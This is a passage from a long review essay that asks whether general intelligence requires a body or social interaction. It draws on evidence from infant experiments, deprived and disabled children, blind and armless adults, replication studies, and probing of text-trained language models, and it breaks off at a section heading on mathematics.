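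Other teams had mixed results. One found no benefit immediately after training but more grasping two months later. Another found that babies reached more after practising with mittens that didn't stick. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues then ran a larger test in Sweden and published their plan before collecting data. They randomly assigned 96 babies to sticky mittens, to watching or to no training, and measured each reach with motion sensors on the thumb and finger. After two weeks, babies in all three groups reached more often, and the mittens made no difference. Libertus had helped produce the original positive results, so it is harder to blame the failure on hostile experimenters. The parents may have given too little training, about 90 minutes in total, although babies who had more did no better.

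The mittens seem to have a more reliable effect on how babies understand other people. In the usual test, a baby watches someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the baby gets bored. The experimenter then swaps the toys, and the person reaches either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. A baby who looks longer when the person reaches for the other toy has apparently noticed which toy the person wanted. Three-month-olds looked longer at this change after only 200 seconds with sticky mittens, while untrained babies did not. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies that found such effects.

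Some of those studies compared using the mittens with watching, so they are better evidence than the motor studies that acting adds something to watching. Sarah Gerson and Amanda Woodward compared babies who used the mittens with matched babies who watched similar actions, and only the babies who had acted identified the goal of another person's reach. The effect disappeared when that person reached for toys the babies had not trained with. In a separate experiment, using the mittens helped babies see that one ball had caused another to move, but again the babies could not apply this to a new situation.

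### Learning from a live person

Michael Tomasello thinks human thinking is special because it develops through cooperation, not because humans handle objects. Before they can talk, babies look where an adult is looking and draw the adult's attention to things. *How relevant is social interaction in second language learning?* describes this "joint attention" as a common ground in which adults can guide a child to what is worth learning. Later, children pursue goals with others, which requires them to see the task from a partner's side and say things the partner will understand. They then learn to do the same in their own heads. Tomasello thinks a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like an ape.

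In 2007, he and his colleagues compared about 100 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and about 100 two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better on problems that required learning from someone or reading their intentions. Chimpanzees have excellent hands and spend years exploring with them, so a body clearly isn't enough for human intelligence. The experiment is weaker evidence that social life makes up the difference. Critics such as David Leavens point out that the children had grown up in human families and the apes had not, and that humans ran the tests.

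*Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested the need for a live partner more directly. Young babies can tell apart the sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get worse at distinguishing sounds their own language doesn't use. In 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes, a Mandarin speaker read to and played with nine-month-old American babies, while a comparison group had the same sessions in English. The researchers then taught each baby to turn its head when a repeated sound changed, and tested it on two Mandarin consonants that English speakers find hard to distinguish. The Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After about five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

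Other babies watched the same speakers on DVD or only heard the soundtrack. They did no better than the babies who had heard only English, even though they heard more Mandarin than the babies with live speakers, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000. So hearing more speech does not explain the live speakers' advantage.

The difference between the live and recorded sessions may have come from attention. Observers rated the babies' attentiveness on a five-point scale, giving 3.53 to those with a live speaker, 2.79 to those watching the DVD and 1.48 to those with only sound. The samples were also small, and only ten babies finished the live Mandarin sessions. Kuhl and colleagues ran the live and recorded sessions as separate experiments, so the babies were not randomly assigned to a live speaker or a recording.

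A later experiment by Kuhl's group supports the attention explanation. Babies watched Mandarin videos on a touchscreen, and those who watched with another baby showed signs of learning in their brain responses, even though the other baby knew no Mandarin. In UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018), Kuhl said that "a social partner increases arousal, and arousal in turn increases learning". On this explanation, company helps a baby use information already in the recording.

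For older children, whether a teacher responds to them matters more than whether the teacher is in the room. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment in which toddlers aged 24 to 30 months heard made-up verbs such as "meeping" from a person in front of them, a person on a video call, or a recording of a call with another child. They learned the verbs in person and on the call but not from the recording. The recording had the same kind of content as the call, but the person in it could not respond to the child watching.

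Even responsiveness isn't always necessary for learning. *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* reports that 64 toddlers learned a new word better when they watched a speaker talk to another adult than when the speaker addressed them, whether the speaker was live or on video. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, babies have regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race by watching videos, and unfamiliar musical rhythms by listening to a CD at home. The need for a live partner that Kuhl and colleagues found in nine-month-olds therefore seems to be specific to speech, and possibly to how they presented it.

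### Children in Romanian institutions

While these experiments concern single skills, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project measured general intelligence, in children who had suffered much broader deprivation. Romanian institutions had many children for each carer, kept to rigid schedules and left children alone for long periods. Earlier researchers had found that children did better after leaving such institutions, but families might have chosen the healthiest and brightest, as Science News' *Foster care benefits abandoned kids* explains.

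The Bucharest researchers avoided this by drawing names from a hat. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how they recruited 136 children from six institutions, who were 22 months old on average, and placed half with foster families they had trained. The other half stayed in the institutions, at least at first. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

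Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, reported the early results, and NEJM Clinician lists the average scores on cognitive tests:

| Group | Score at 42 months | Score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 |
| Foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Remained in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 |

Foster care raised scores by about eight points at 54 months, a large effect for a change in upbringing but only a fifth of the gap. Children who moved before the age of two had gained more at 42 months, but by 54 months the age at which they moved no longer made a significant difference. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) still found a difference of nine IQ points at age 18. The true benefit of a family may be larger, because many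 of the children assigned to stay in institutions later left too, and the researchers still counted them in their original group.

It is harder to say which part of foster care raised intelligence. Humphreys and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better caregiving and more secure attachment. Somers, in a university summary of a later analysis, notes that the programme aimed to improve relationships, not IQ, yet IQ was among the things it changed most. That fits the idea that intelligence grows out of social life, but foster families also talk to children, have toys and let children explore the house. *Associations between physical growth and general cognitive functioning in international adoptees* lists poor sensory, cognitive and language stimulation among the harms of institutions, along with unresponsive care. The random assignment shows that foster care as a whole raised intelligence,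 but it can't separate the effects of conversation, affection and movement. Children in the institutions also had bodies, so the experiment doesn't test whether intelligence requires one.

### What acting adds to seeing

A kitten that walks around a drum knows when it moved, so it can learn which changes in its view it caused. It can also choose where to go next and find out whether it was right. A kitten carried passively around the drum sees the same things but can do neither.

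A network could learn the link between movement and view from recordings. Trained on records from Coelho Mollo and Millière's imaginary sensorigraph, for example, it could learn what usually happens when a person turns her head. Researchers have already trained a model on video from a camera on a child's head, so it learned from views that the child's movements produced. But a network that learns from recordings cannot try something the person never tried. This matters most for learning about causes, as in Rafiee and Sutton's example of the broken traffic light.

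Software agents can also choose an action and see the result, though. If the benefit comes from doing this, the kitten and mitten experiments support training AI on its own actions, but they don't show whether those actions have to be physical.

In social learning, too, a teacher's responses can be separated from the teacher's physical presence. On a video call, a teacher can respond to a toddler from a thousand miles away. Software can also respond to a learner, and people can respond to a chatbot by correcting its answers. The social learning Tomasello describes goes beyond correction because it involves shared goals, and none of these experiments shows whether a machine could get the same benefit from working with people through text.

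### From infants to machines

In *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, Kremelberg cites findings that human thought and language depend on the body, says this evidence "likely applies to all agents", and concludes that AGI needs a body, preferably one much like ours. The experiments don't support extending the findings to all agents. They can show that an animal's brain needs certain experience, sometimes at a certain age, but not whether the task itself requires that experience or only that kind of brain does.

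There is good reason to suspect that these results come from how brains evolved, rather than from what learning in general requires. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that early language learning is "experience-expectant", a neuroscience term for development that relies on something the environment reliably provides. Nearly every kitten that could see could also walk, and nearly every baby who heard speech heard it from someone nearby. Evolution could therefore produce brains that rely on those conditions, and there was little pressure to produce brains that could manage without them. Such a brain will do badly when an experimenter removes those conditions, even if another kind of learner could succeed with what remains.

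Kuhl and colleagues mention computer models that learn the sound categories of a language from speech, and learn them better from the exaggerated way adults talk to babies. These models have no social partner and no arousal for a partner to raise. Although nine-month-olds failed to learn Mandarin consonants from a DVD, a learner can evidently get this sort of information from a recording.

Learning consonants is a long way from general intelligence, and the learning claim could still be true of planning or of understanding other people. Kremelberg allows that if embodied experience is not the only way to give a machine's symbols meaning, it may at least be an efficient one. Developmental experiments are better evidence for this weaker claim, because they show that learners make progress when they cause changes themselves and when people respond to them. They are poor evidence about what happens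 to a learner who never has such experience. Held and Hein's riders caught up after two days of freedom, and no one would deliberately raise a child without movement or company as an experiment. A closer test of what a human mind can do without is the development of children who grow up unable to crawl or reach, and of those deaf children who spend their early years without a language they can perceive.

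## Evidence from adults and children with different bodies and senses

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles. Children with type 2, the intermediate form, can sit but cannot crawl or walk. Healthy babies who can crawl are better at finding a hidden toy than babies of the same age who can't. If children learn about space by moving through it, children with type 2 should be bad at spatial tasks.

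*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments with children aged 20 to 37 months who had spinal muscular atrophy type 2 and had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In the first, an experimenter hid an object under one of several cups on a tray, then turned the tray halfway round before the child could search. The 12 children with the disease did as well as healthy children of the same age. In the second, the experimenter moved an object out of sight among three hiding places, and 14 children with the disease did better than the healthy group. The third tested French words for spatial relations. Twelve children with the disease understood the words as well as healthy children and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind", which most children find difficult.

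Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest two explanations. A child who can't fetch a toy has to get someone else to fetch it, and so has a good reason to learn the word "behind". The children may also watch more carefully. In the second experiment, they were slower than healthy children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the next, so weak muscles can't fully explain the delay. The samples were small, and the children could still reach for a cup, but the experiments are strong evidence that a child can learn about space without travelling through it.

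Type 1 is more severe, and untreated babies never sit up on their own. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 Italian children with type 1, aged 3 to 11. The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test in which the child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each option in turn and the child signalled yes or no, with an eyebrow if necessary. The median IQ was 120, where 100 is average. The ten most severely affected children had the same median IQ as the other twelve, although their median score for movement was 13 out of 64, compared with 32 for the others. Two of the ten, who had shown signs of the disease at or soon after birth and had never been able to hold up their heads, scored 120 and 110.

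The true average for type 1 may well be lower, because Zappa and colleagues left out those of the clinic's 74 patients who had no reliable way to signal yes and no or who had low blood oxygen. Pattern puzzles also test only one part of intelligence, though 13 of the children took a grammar test too, and their median score was exactly average. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with type 1 who had cognitive impairments.

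*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, gives the learning claim some support. It tested 32 toddlers with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy who had received one of the drugs or gene therapies now available. Their median cognitive score was 85, the bottom of the normal range, and 14 scored below that range. Children who used their hands more skilfully had higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), but scores did not vary significantly with overall motor strength. One would expect this if handling objects builds intelligence and moving around does not.

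Biagi and colleagues also mention more mundane explanations. Hand control and thinking rely on some of the same brain circuits, the disease might harm both, and some items in the cognitive test required the toddlers to reach for or handle objects. The treated toddlers were much stronger than the untreated Italian children, with a median of 51.5 on the same 64-point movement scale, yet they scored lower on cognition. The two groups differed in age and took different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that more movement leads to more intelligence.

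### Deaf children without an early language

Children with spinal muscular atrophy can hardly move, but they understand what people say to them. Many deaf children, by contrast, can move around and handle objects freely but can't perceive the language their families speak. According to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and in a US survey from 2009 to 2010 only about 6% of hearing parents reported using American Sign Language. Researchers call it language deprivation when a deaf child has no sign language from birth and gets little from speech.

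Deaf children's delays seem to come from late access to language rather than from deafness itself. Those who sign from birth go through the same stages of language as hearing children and reach the same cognitive milestones, while those who start after the age of about five to seven are usually delayed. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* links early signing to both grammar and reasoning by analogy. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* also reports gaps in general knowledge and slow progress at school. Some of the damage may be permanent. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* reports that people who learned the language later were less sensitive to its grammar, and concludes that too little language early in life has irreversible effects.

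Much of the research concerns how deaf children understand other people's minds. In a typical test, someone puts a toy in a box and leaves, an experimenter moves it to a cupboard, and the child predicts where the person will look for it. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes two studies of deaf children who were years behind in language. They were also late to understand that someone could hold a false belief, even when the task required almost no language. Children who knew more words and more of the relevant grammar did better. So the children seem to have needed language to develop the idea of a false belief, not just to follow the instructions.

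*Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* used brain scans to separate the effect of language from the effect of age. It compared children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language, including 12 deaf children who had first encountered it up to seven years late. As children develop, one region on the right side of the brain becomes more specialised for thinking about what others think. In the late starters, this region responded like that of younger children who had used language for a similar time, rather than like that of children their own age who had signed from birth. The late starters had moved around and handled objects for as long as other children their age, so physical experience did not make up for the missing years of language.

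*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes an exception to this pattern: a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people at understanding sarcasm and complicated beliefs, regardless of when they had learned to sign. The review notes that the researchers included participants who got the control questions wrong, and that the test probably relied on written language. The study also had few native signers.

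These results fit the social version of the learning claim better than the physical one. They can't separate the effects of language from those of the rest of social life, because a child who shares no language with her parents also misses most of what people do together by talking. But they show that a healthy body, sight and ordinary freedom to explore are not enough for typical cognitive development.

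### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" meant their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this sort of idea with 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people. On average, the blind participants ranked 13 animals by size in nearly the same order as sighted people. Individually they were less reliable, matching an online sighted group 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted people in the laboratory.

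The participants then sorted 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The blind and sighted groups sorted them similarly by shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less similarly by colour (0.35). Sighted people made piles of animals of the same colour, such as white or pink, but blind people's piles showed no such pattern.

This would be odd if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, since sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a swan is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is white.

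Blind people understand how colour works. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 blind and 19 sighted participants about the colours of various objects (54, according to Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society). The blind participants knew fewer of the colours, but they were just as good at judging whether two things of the same kind would share a colour, as two lemons do and two cars may not. They could do this even for objects they had never heard of, which would have been impossible if they had only memorised pairs of words such as "banana" and "yellow".

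Blind people's knowledge is still more limited in some areas. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them. Sighted people tend to feel that red is heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found a weaker form of the same tendency in people who had been blind since early life. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures as often as sighted people to represent objects that can be handled, but less often for animals and for objects that can't be handled.

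Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Psychologists Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, think brain scans make it unlikely that blind people understand colour through their other senses. In one of the studies they review, from the group of Yanchao Bi and Alfonso Caramazza, blind and sighted people thought about the typical colours of fruits and vegetables. In both groups, things of similar colour produced similar activity in part of the temporal lobe that researchers associate with abstract knowledge. Only the sighted people also showed this pattern in a region of the visual cortex that handles colour. Sighted people therefore seem to have two forms of colour knowledge, one of which can develop without sight.

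Scans can't show whether a person needs either form to answer a question, but blind people can give quite sophisticated answers without the visual form. This fits Harnad's view that a learner has to ground only some words and can learn the rest through language. It doesn't show that someone could start with no grounded words, since blind people hear, touch and move.

### People born without arms

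According to motor theories of action recognition, people understand other people's actions by unconsciously imitating them in their own motor system. People born without arms can't imitate hand actions this way. Ostarek and Bottini report that Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that these people understand and remember hand actions as well as others do. When they watch a hand action, their eyes move ahead to where the hand is going, as other people's do.

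*Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes another experiment, in which one man who was born without upper limbs and had never felt a phantom hand judged whether drawings showed left or right hands. People usually take longer when the drawn hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own, and psychologists took this to mean that they imagine moving their own hand into place. But the man was as fast and accurate as the control group, and awkward positions slowed him down in the same way.

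Other results are more mixed. Ostarek and Bottini cite research in which people born without one or both hands took about a second longer than others on the same task, and a study in which people born without hands had worse short-term memory for actions. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* extended the work on recognising actions, and again found that people born without upper limbs recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people. But it reversed part of the earlier conclusion, concluding that simulating a movement with the relevant body part does help in difficult conditions.

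Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports efficient recognition of expressions in people whose faces had been paralysed from birth. Vision alone is evidently enough for this, although according to the study such people may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate.

People without arms can learn what hands do by watching them, which matters for the learning claim. Having hands might still make this learning faster, or more reliable when the view is poor. A robot that had to use hands would need to learn much more, because recognising a grasp is far easier than making one.

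### Simulating actions to understand words

Many laboratory studies suggest that people use their motor systems to understand language. The best-known example is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants held down a button while they read a sentence such as "Art handed you the pen". If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed another button that was either nearer to their body or farther away. They responded faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the pen. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds on responses that averaged about 1.8 seconds. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that readers simulate the pen coming towards them, which makes it easier to move their hand that way.

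*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) repeated a later version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with a plan published in advance. Participants heard the sentences, and a coloured square indicated which button to use. The analysis covered 1,278 people. The team, which included both Glenberg and Kaschak, had decided beforehand that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the average for native English speakers was within about 10 milliseconds of zero.

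Defenders of embodied cognition have looked for patterns in the data that an average would hide. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, reports that the results had two peaks in almost every English-speaking laboratory, with some people faster when the directions matched and others slower. The paper also notes that the procedure was complicated because participants had to decide on each trial both whether to respond and in which direction. Both groups may have been simulating, with the complications changing how the simulation affected their speed. But the theory had predicted that people would be faster, and nobody said in advance who would be slower. To support this explanation, someone would have to predict which people belong to which group and then run the experiment again.

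Even if the effect had been reliable, it might not have shown that people simulate what a whole sentence describes. *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests that they could be reacting to the last few words, such as "to you".

Brain damage is a more direct test because it shows what happens when the motor system stops working properly. Parkinson's disease disrupts the brain's control of movement, and many studies have found that patients have particular trouble with words for actions. Ostarek and Bottini note that many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways too. A more recent preregistered study with closely matched wording found no such deficit. Some stroke patients can no longer perform actions properly but still know what the actions are. In another study, damage near the brain's hand area made people worse at telling left hands from right but not at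 naming actions or judging which words were related. That study didn't report reaction times, which might have revealed a smaller problem.

Researchers can also disturb the motor system temporarily, with magnetic pulses or by keeping people's hands busy. In one experiment that Ostarek and Bottini describe, 198 people judged whether words referred to living things while making meaningless hand movements. The movements slowed them more for things that people have more experience handling. In a parallel experiment with 205 people, a distracting visual task interfered most with words for things people know by sight. Both experiments had larger samples than the original sentence experiment, and they suggest that typical adults use their senses and movements when they think about what words mean. But people slowed by a second or less still understand the word, so these results don't show that people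 need simulation to think.

### How much of the learning claim survives

A defender of embodied cognition can reply that none of these people lacked a body. Someone born without arms has watched other people's hands all their life, someone born blind can touch a lemon, and a child who can't crawl can be carried to the window. Ostarek and Bottini give this reply some support. When typical adults think about actions, the visual areas of the brain that handle motion respond consistently, but the motor areas do not. Sight may therefore supply most of the meaning of action words even for people who have arms. Morey and colleagues also say that the failed replication undermines only one line of evidence and does not affect the evidence from brain imaging and other kinds of experiment.

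The reply is fair, but each substitute a defender accepts makes the claim less useful for predicting which machines will fail. If watching hands can replace having them, a machine with a camera might learn about hands too. If a child can explore by asking her carers to move things, a chatbot might explore a kitchen by directing a visitor round it.

It seems safe to reject the version of the learning claim that says a person must walk or crawl to become intelligent. A person also doesn't need to have used a limb to understand what it does, though having used it probably helps. The version that requires handling objects is doubtful because the Italian children with type 1 could barely move but solved puzzles better than average. It could still be true, since most of those children could move a little, and the study of treated toddlers found that hand skill and cognition were correlated.

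The evidence is still consistent with a much weaker physical version, in which a developing human may need some senses and some way of influencing what happens, even if only by moving an eyebrow. It is also consistent with the social version, because every child in these studies who did well had people to communicate with, and deaf children without an accessible language often fell behind despite having almost no physical limitations.

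Neither remaining version of the claim is easy to apply to machines. A child who has hardly ever moved may need so little physical experience because evolution has already supplied what that experience would have taught her. A neural network starts without that inheritance, so it might need more physical experience than she did, unless it can get the equivalent from text.

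## What models trained mainly on text have learned about the physical world

A language model trained only on text might learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. The people who wrote the text had seen these colours, and their use of colour words may reflect how the colours look.

### Colour words inside a text model

As a model reads a word, each layer of its network turns the word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Probing is a way of finding out what information these vectors contain. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, probed BERT, an early text-only model, and two similar models. They worked in four steps:

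1. They took the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in a three-dimensional colour space called CIELAB, where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. For each of 18 common colour words, Abdou and colleagues averaged the positions of the chips people had called by that name.
2. They put each colour word into the same 366 sentence frames, such as "the skirt is red", ran the sentences through the model and averaged the resulting vectors.
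3. They calculated how similar every pair of words was, once by vector and once by colour. For the vectors they used an ordinary correlation. For the colours they used exp(−0.001 × *d*²), where *d* is the distance between the two. Colours 10 units apart score 0.90 and colours 50 units apart score 0.08, so all very different colours count as about equally unlike.
4. They compared the two sets of similarities using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

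The rank correlation (τ) between colour similarity in BERT's best layer and in human vision was 0.24. This means the two rankings matched roughly 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours was more alike, compared with 50% by chance. The match was weak but real, since it disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours.

Their second method gave a stronger result. They fitted an equation that turns word vectors into positions in the colour space, and tested it on colours left out of the fitting. It explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than the same equation did with shuffled colours. But simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 70 to 72 on the same measure, so ordinary word statistics evidently contain much of the structure of colour.

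A model could have learned how colours relate to one another without being able to identify which one is red. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tried to teach GPT-3, a much larger text-only model, to match names to colours from a few examples. They gave it a list of colours written as amounts of red, green and blue light, each with its name. The list covered the main colours and shades of red, and GPT-3 then had to name shades of blue. Its first answer was right 23% of the time, under lenient scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". It got 30% on compass directions, which they represented as the position of a 1 in a grid of 0s. Models about a hundredth of the size did much worse on colours and no better than guessing on directions.

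To test whether GPT-3 had simply memorised colour codes from the web, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that every name went with the wrong code but the relations between colours stayed the same. A model that knows how colours are related should be able to adjust, just as a lost hiker who is told that east is north can infer that west is south. GPT-3 scored 21% in the rotated space, compared with 11% when names and codes were matched at random. These are low scores from an old model, but they fit Harnad's view that only some words need grounding.

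### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Colour is a small and unusually orderly subject. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered 4,442 words, using two large sets of human ratings. People rated general qualities of words, such as how pleasant or concrete they are, and how much they experience the things the words refer to through each of six senses or through actions with each of five parts of the body.

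Xu and colleagues asked four models from 2023 the same questions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They had to reword the questions to ask what humans experience, because they kept getting the answer that a model has no body. For each kind of rating, they then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with individual people's less than people's ratings agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

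| Kind of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Comparing whole patterns of ratings gave similar results, except that Google's models did about equally badly on senses and movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in words, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

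Xu and colleagues also looked at the effect of images. According to the available information, GPT-4 and Gemini learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. The models trained with images improved most on the ratings most closely related to vision. How closely a rating was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement for OpenAI's models and about 26% for Google's. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. They also report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. They count this in favour of their conclusions, but DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so images may not be what made GPT-4 better.

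Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tried to close the gap without pictures by training GPT-4o mini further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. On a separate set of English words, the correlation between the model's pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings of movement improved too. However, training in a question-and-answer format brought much smaller gains, so part of the improvement was probably specific to the rating task.

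Newer models do better without special training. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best model's ratings of 751 nouns had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. The gap was much larger when models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", where the best correlation was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between people. The models listed more associated words than people did, and fewer emotions and other inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

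Models do better on other measures. Qiu (2025) reports that models trained only to predict language develop concepts that match human judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity. But it isn't clear how much these comparisons matter for AGI. They test whether a model's associations resemble ours, and a model could draft a good contract with quite different associations for "justice". A model's rating of how much people use their hands with a vase also doesn't show whether it can predict what happens to the vase when someone pulls the tablecloth from under it.

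### How much data a child gets

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that text contains too little information for learning how the world works. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his arithmetic. A large model trains on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or fragments of words, at about 2 bytes each:

10<sup>13</sup> × 2 = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes a million nerve fibres from each eye, each carrying 10 bytes a second:

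16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 1,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

By these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's text. The ratio depends on the assumptions. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives LeCun's figure for all the text on the internet as about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would reduce the ratio to about 12.

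The assumption about nerve fibres matters more, because it implies that the two eyes together send the brain 160 megabits a second, while other estimates are only 1 to 10 megabits. At those lower rates, a four-year-old has received 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which is about a third to three and a half times as much as the model. Text can also be compressed, which would move the ratio back in LeCun's favour, but the factor of 50 still deserves little weight.

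Some bytes are also more informative than others. A baby staring at the ceiling receives as many bytes a minute as one watching somebody tie a shoelace. A sentence saying that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain takes up less than 100 bytes, but a child could watch kettles boil for years without learning this. LeCun replies that the abundant repetition in video helps, because a system that learns by predicting needs regularities to predict.

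A reader commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that anyone comparing models with children should include blind and deafblind people. People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they reason well. The reader adds that the comparison should also count the pictures that current models train on.

Even if LeCun is right about the quantities, his argument supports training on video but doesn't show that a learner needs a body. His proposal, JEPA, is a network that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next in a scene instead of every pixel. This is a version of the grounding claim that developers could act on with recordings.

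Comparing word counts gives more support to the learning claim. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that a child has received about 100 million words of language by age 13. One small model processed the equivalent of 230 billion words in training, after which it could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair 74% of the time. Children may need so much less language because they also see, touch and get answers.

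If so, adding pictures should help a model that has only as much text as a child encounters. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on limited text, models trained with images have so far done worse on language than text-only models. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) tested whether the models needed more processing steps to combine images and text. Running the same layers more than once raised grammar scores by 5.4 percentage points with text alone and 3.7 with images, so it didn't reliably narrow the gap. These models are small, and images may still prove helpful with better methods.

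Children may have a better way of learning than language models do. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children learn more new words from each additional hour of speech as they get older, while language models show no such acceleration, even when trained on speech addressed to children. Bodily experience might cause this acceleration, but so might an inherited learning mechanism.

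### A network trained on one child's view

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on about 60 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, along with transcripts of what the parents said. They trained it to produce similar vectors for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and less similar vectors for mismatched frames and words. The network learned to recognise objects that the parents had named. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, later found units in the network that respond to things the parents had never mentioned, such as a rug.

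Like the kittens in the gondola, this network never chose where to look, but still learned what some words refer to. That is evidence against the strictest learning claim, though only for a small part of language. Some words are easier to learn this way. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports that speech matched what was in view more closely when it contained common words or words for concrete things.

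*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes newer experiments that varied the amount of such video. The networks had to choose which of four pictures a word referred to. Extra data helped far more when the part of the network that processes images had trained on internet pictures than when it had trained on children's video. The best networks grouped words of related meaning together, but their learning didn't progress much like a child's.

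### Mathematics, software and unfamiliar puzzles

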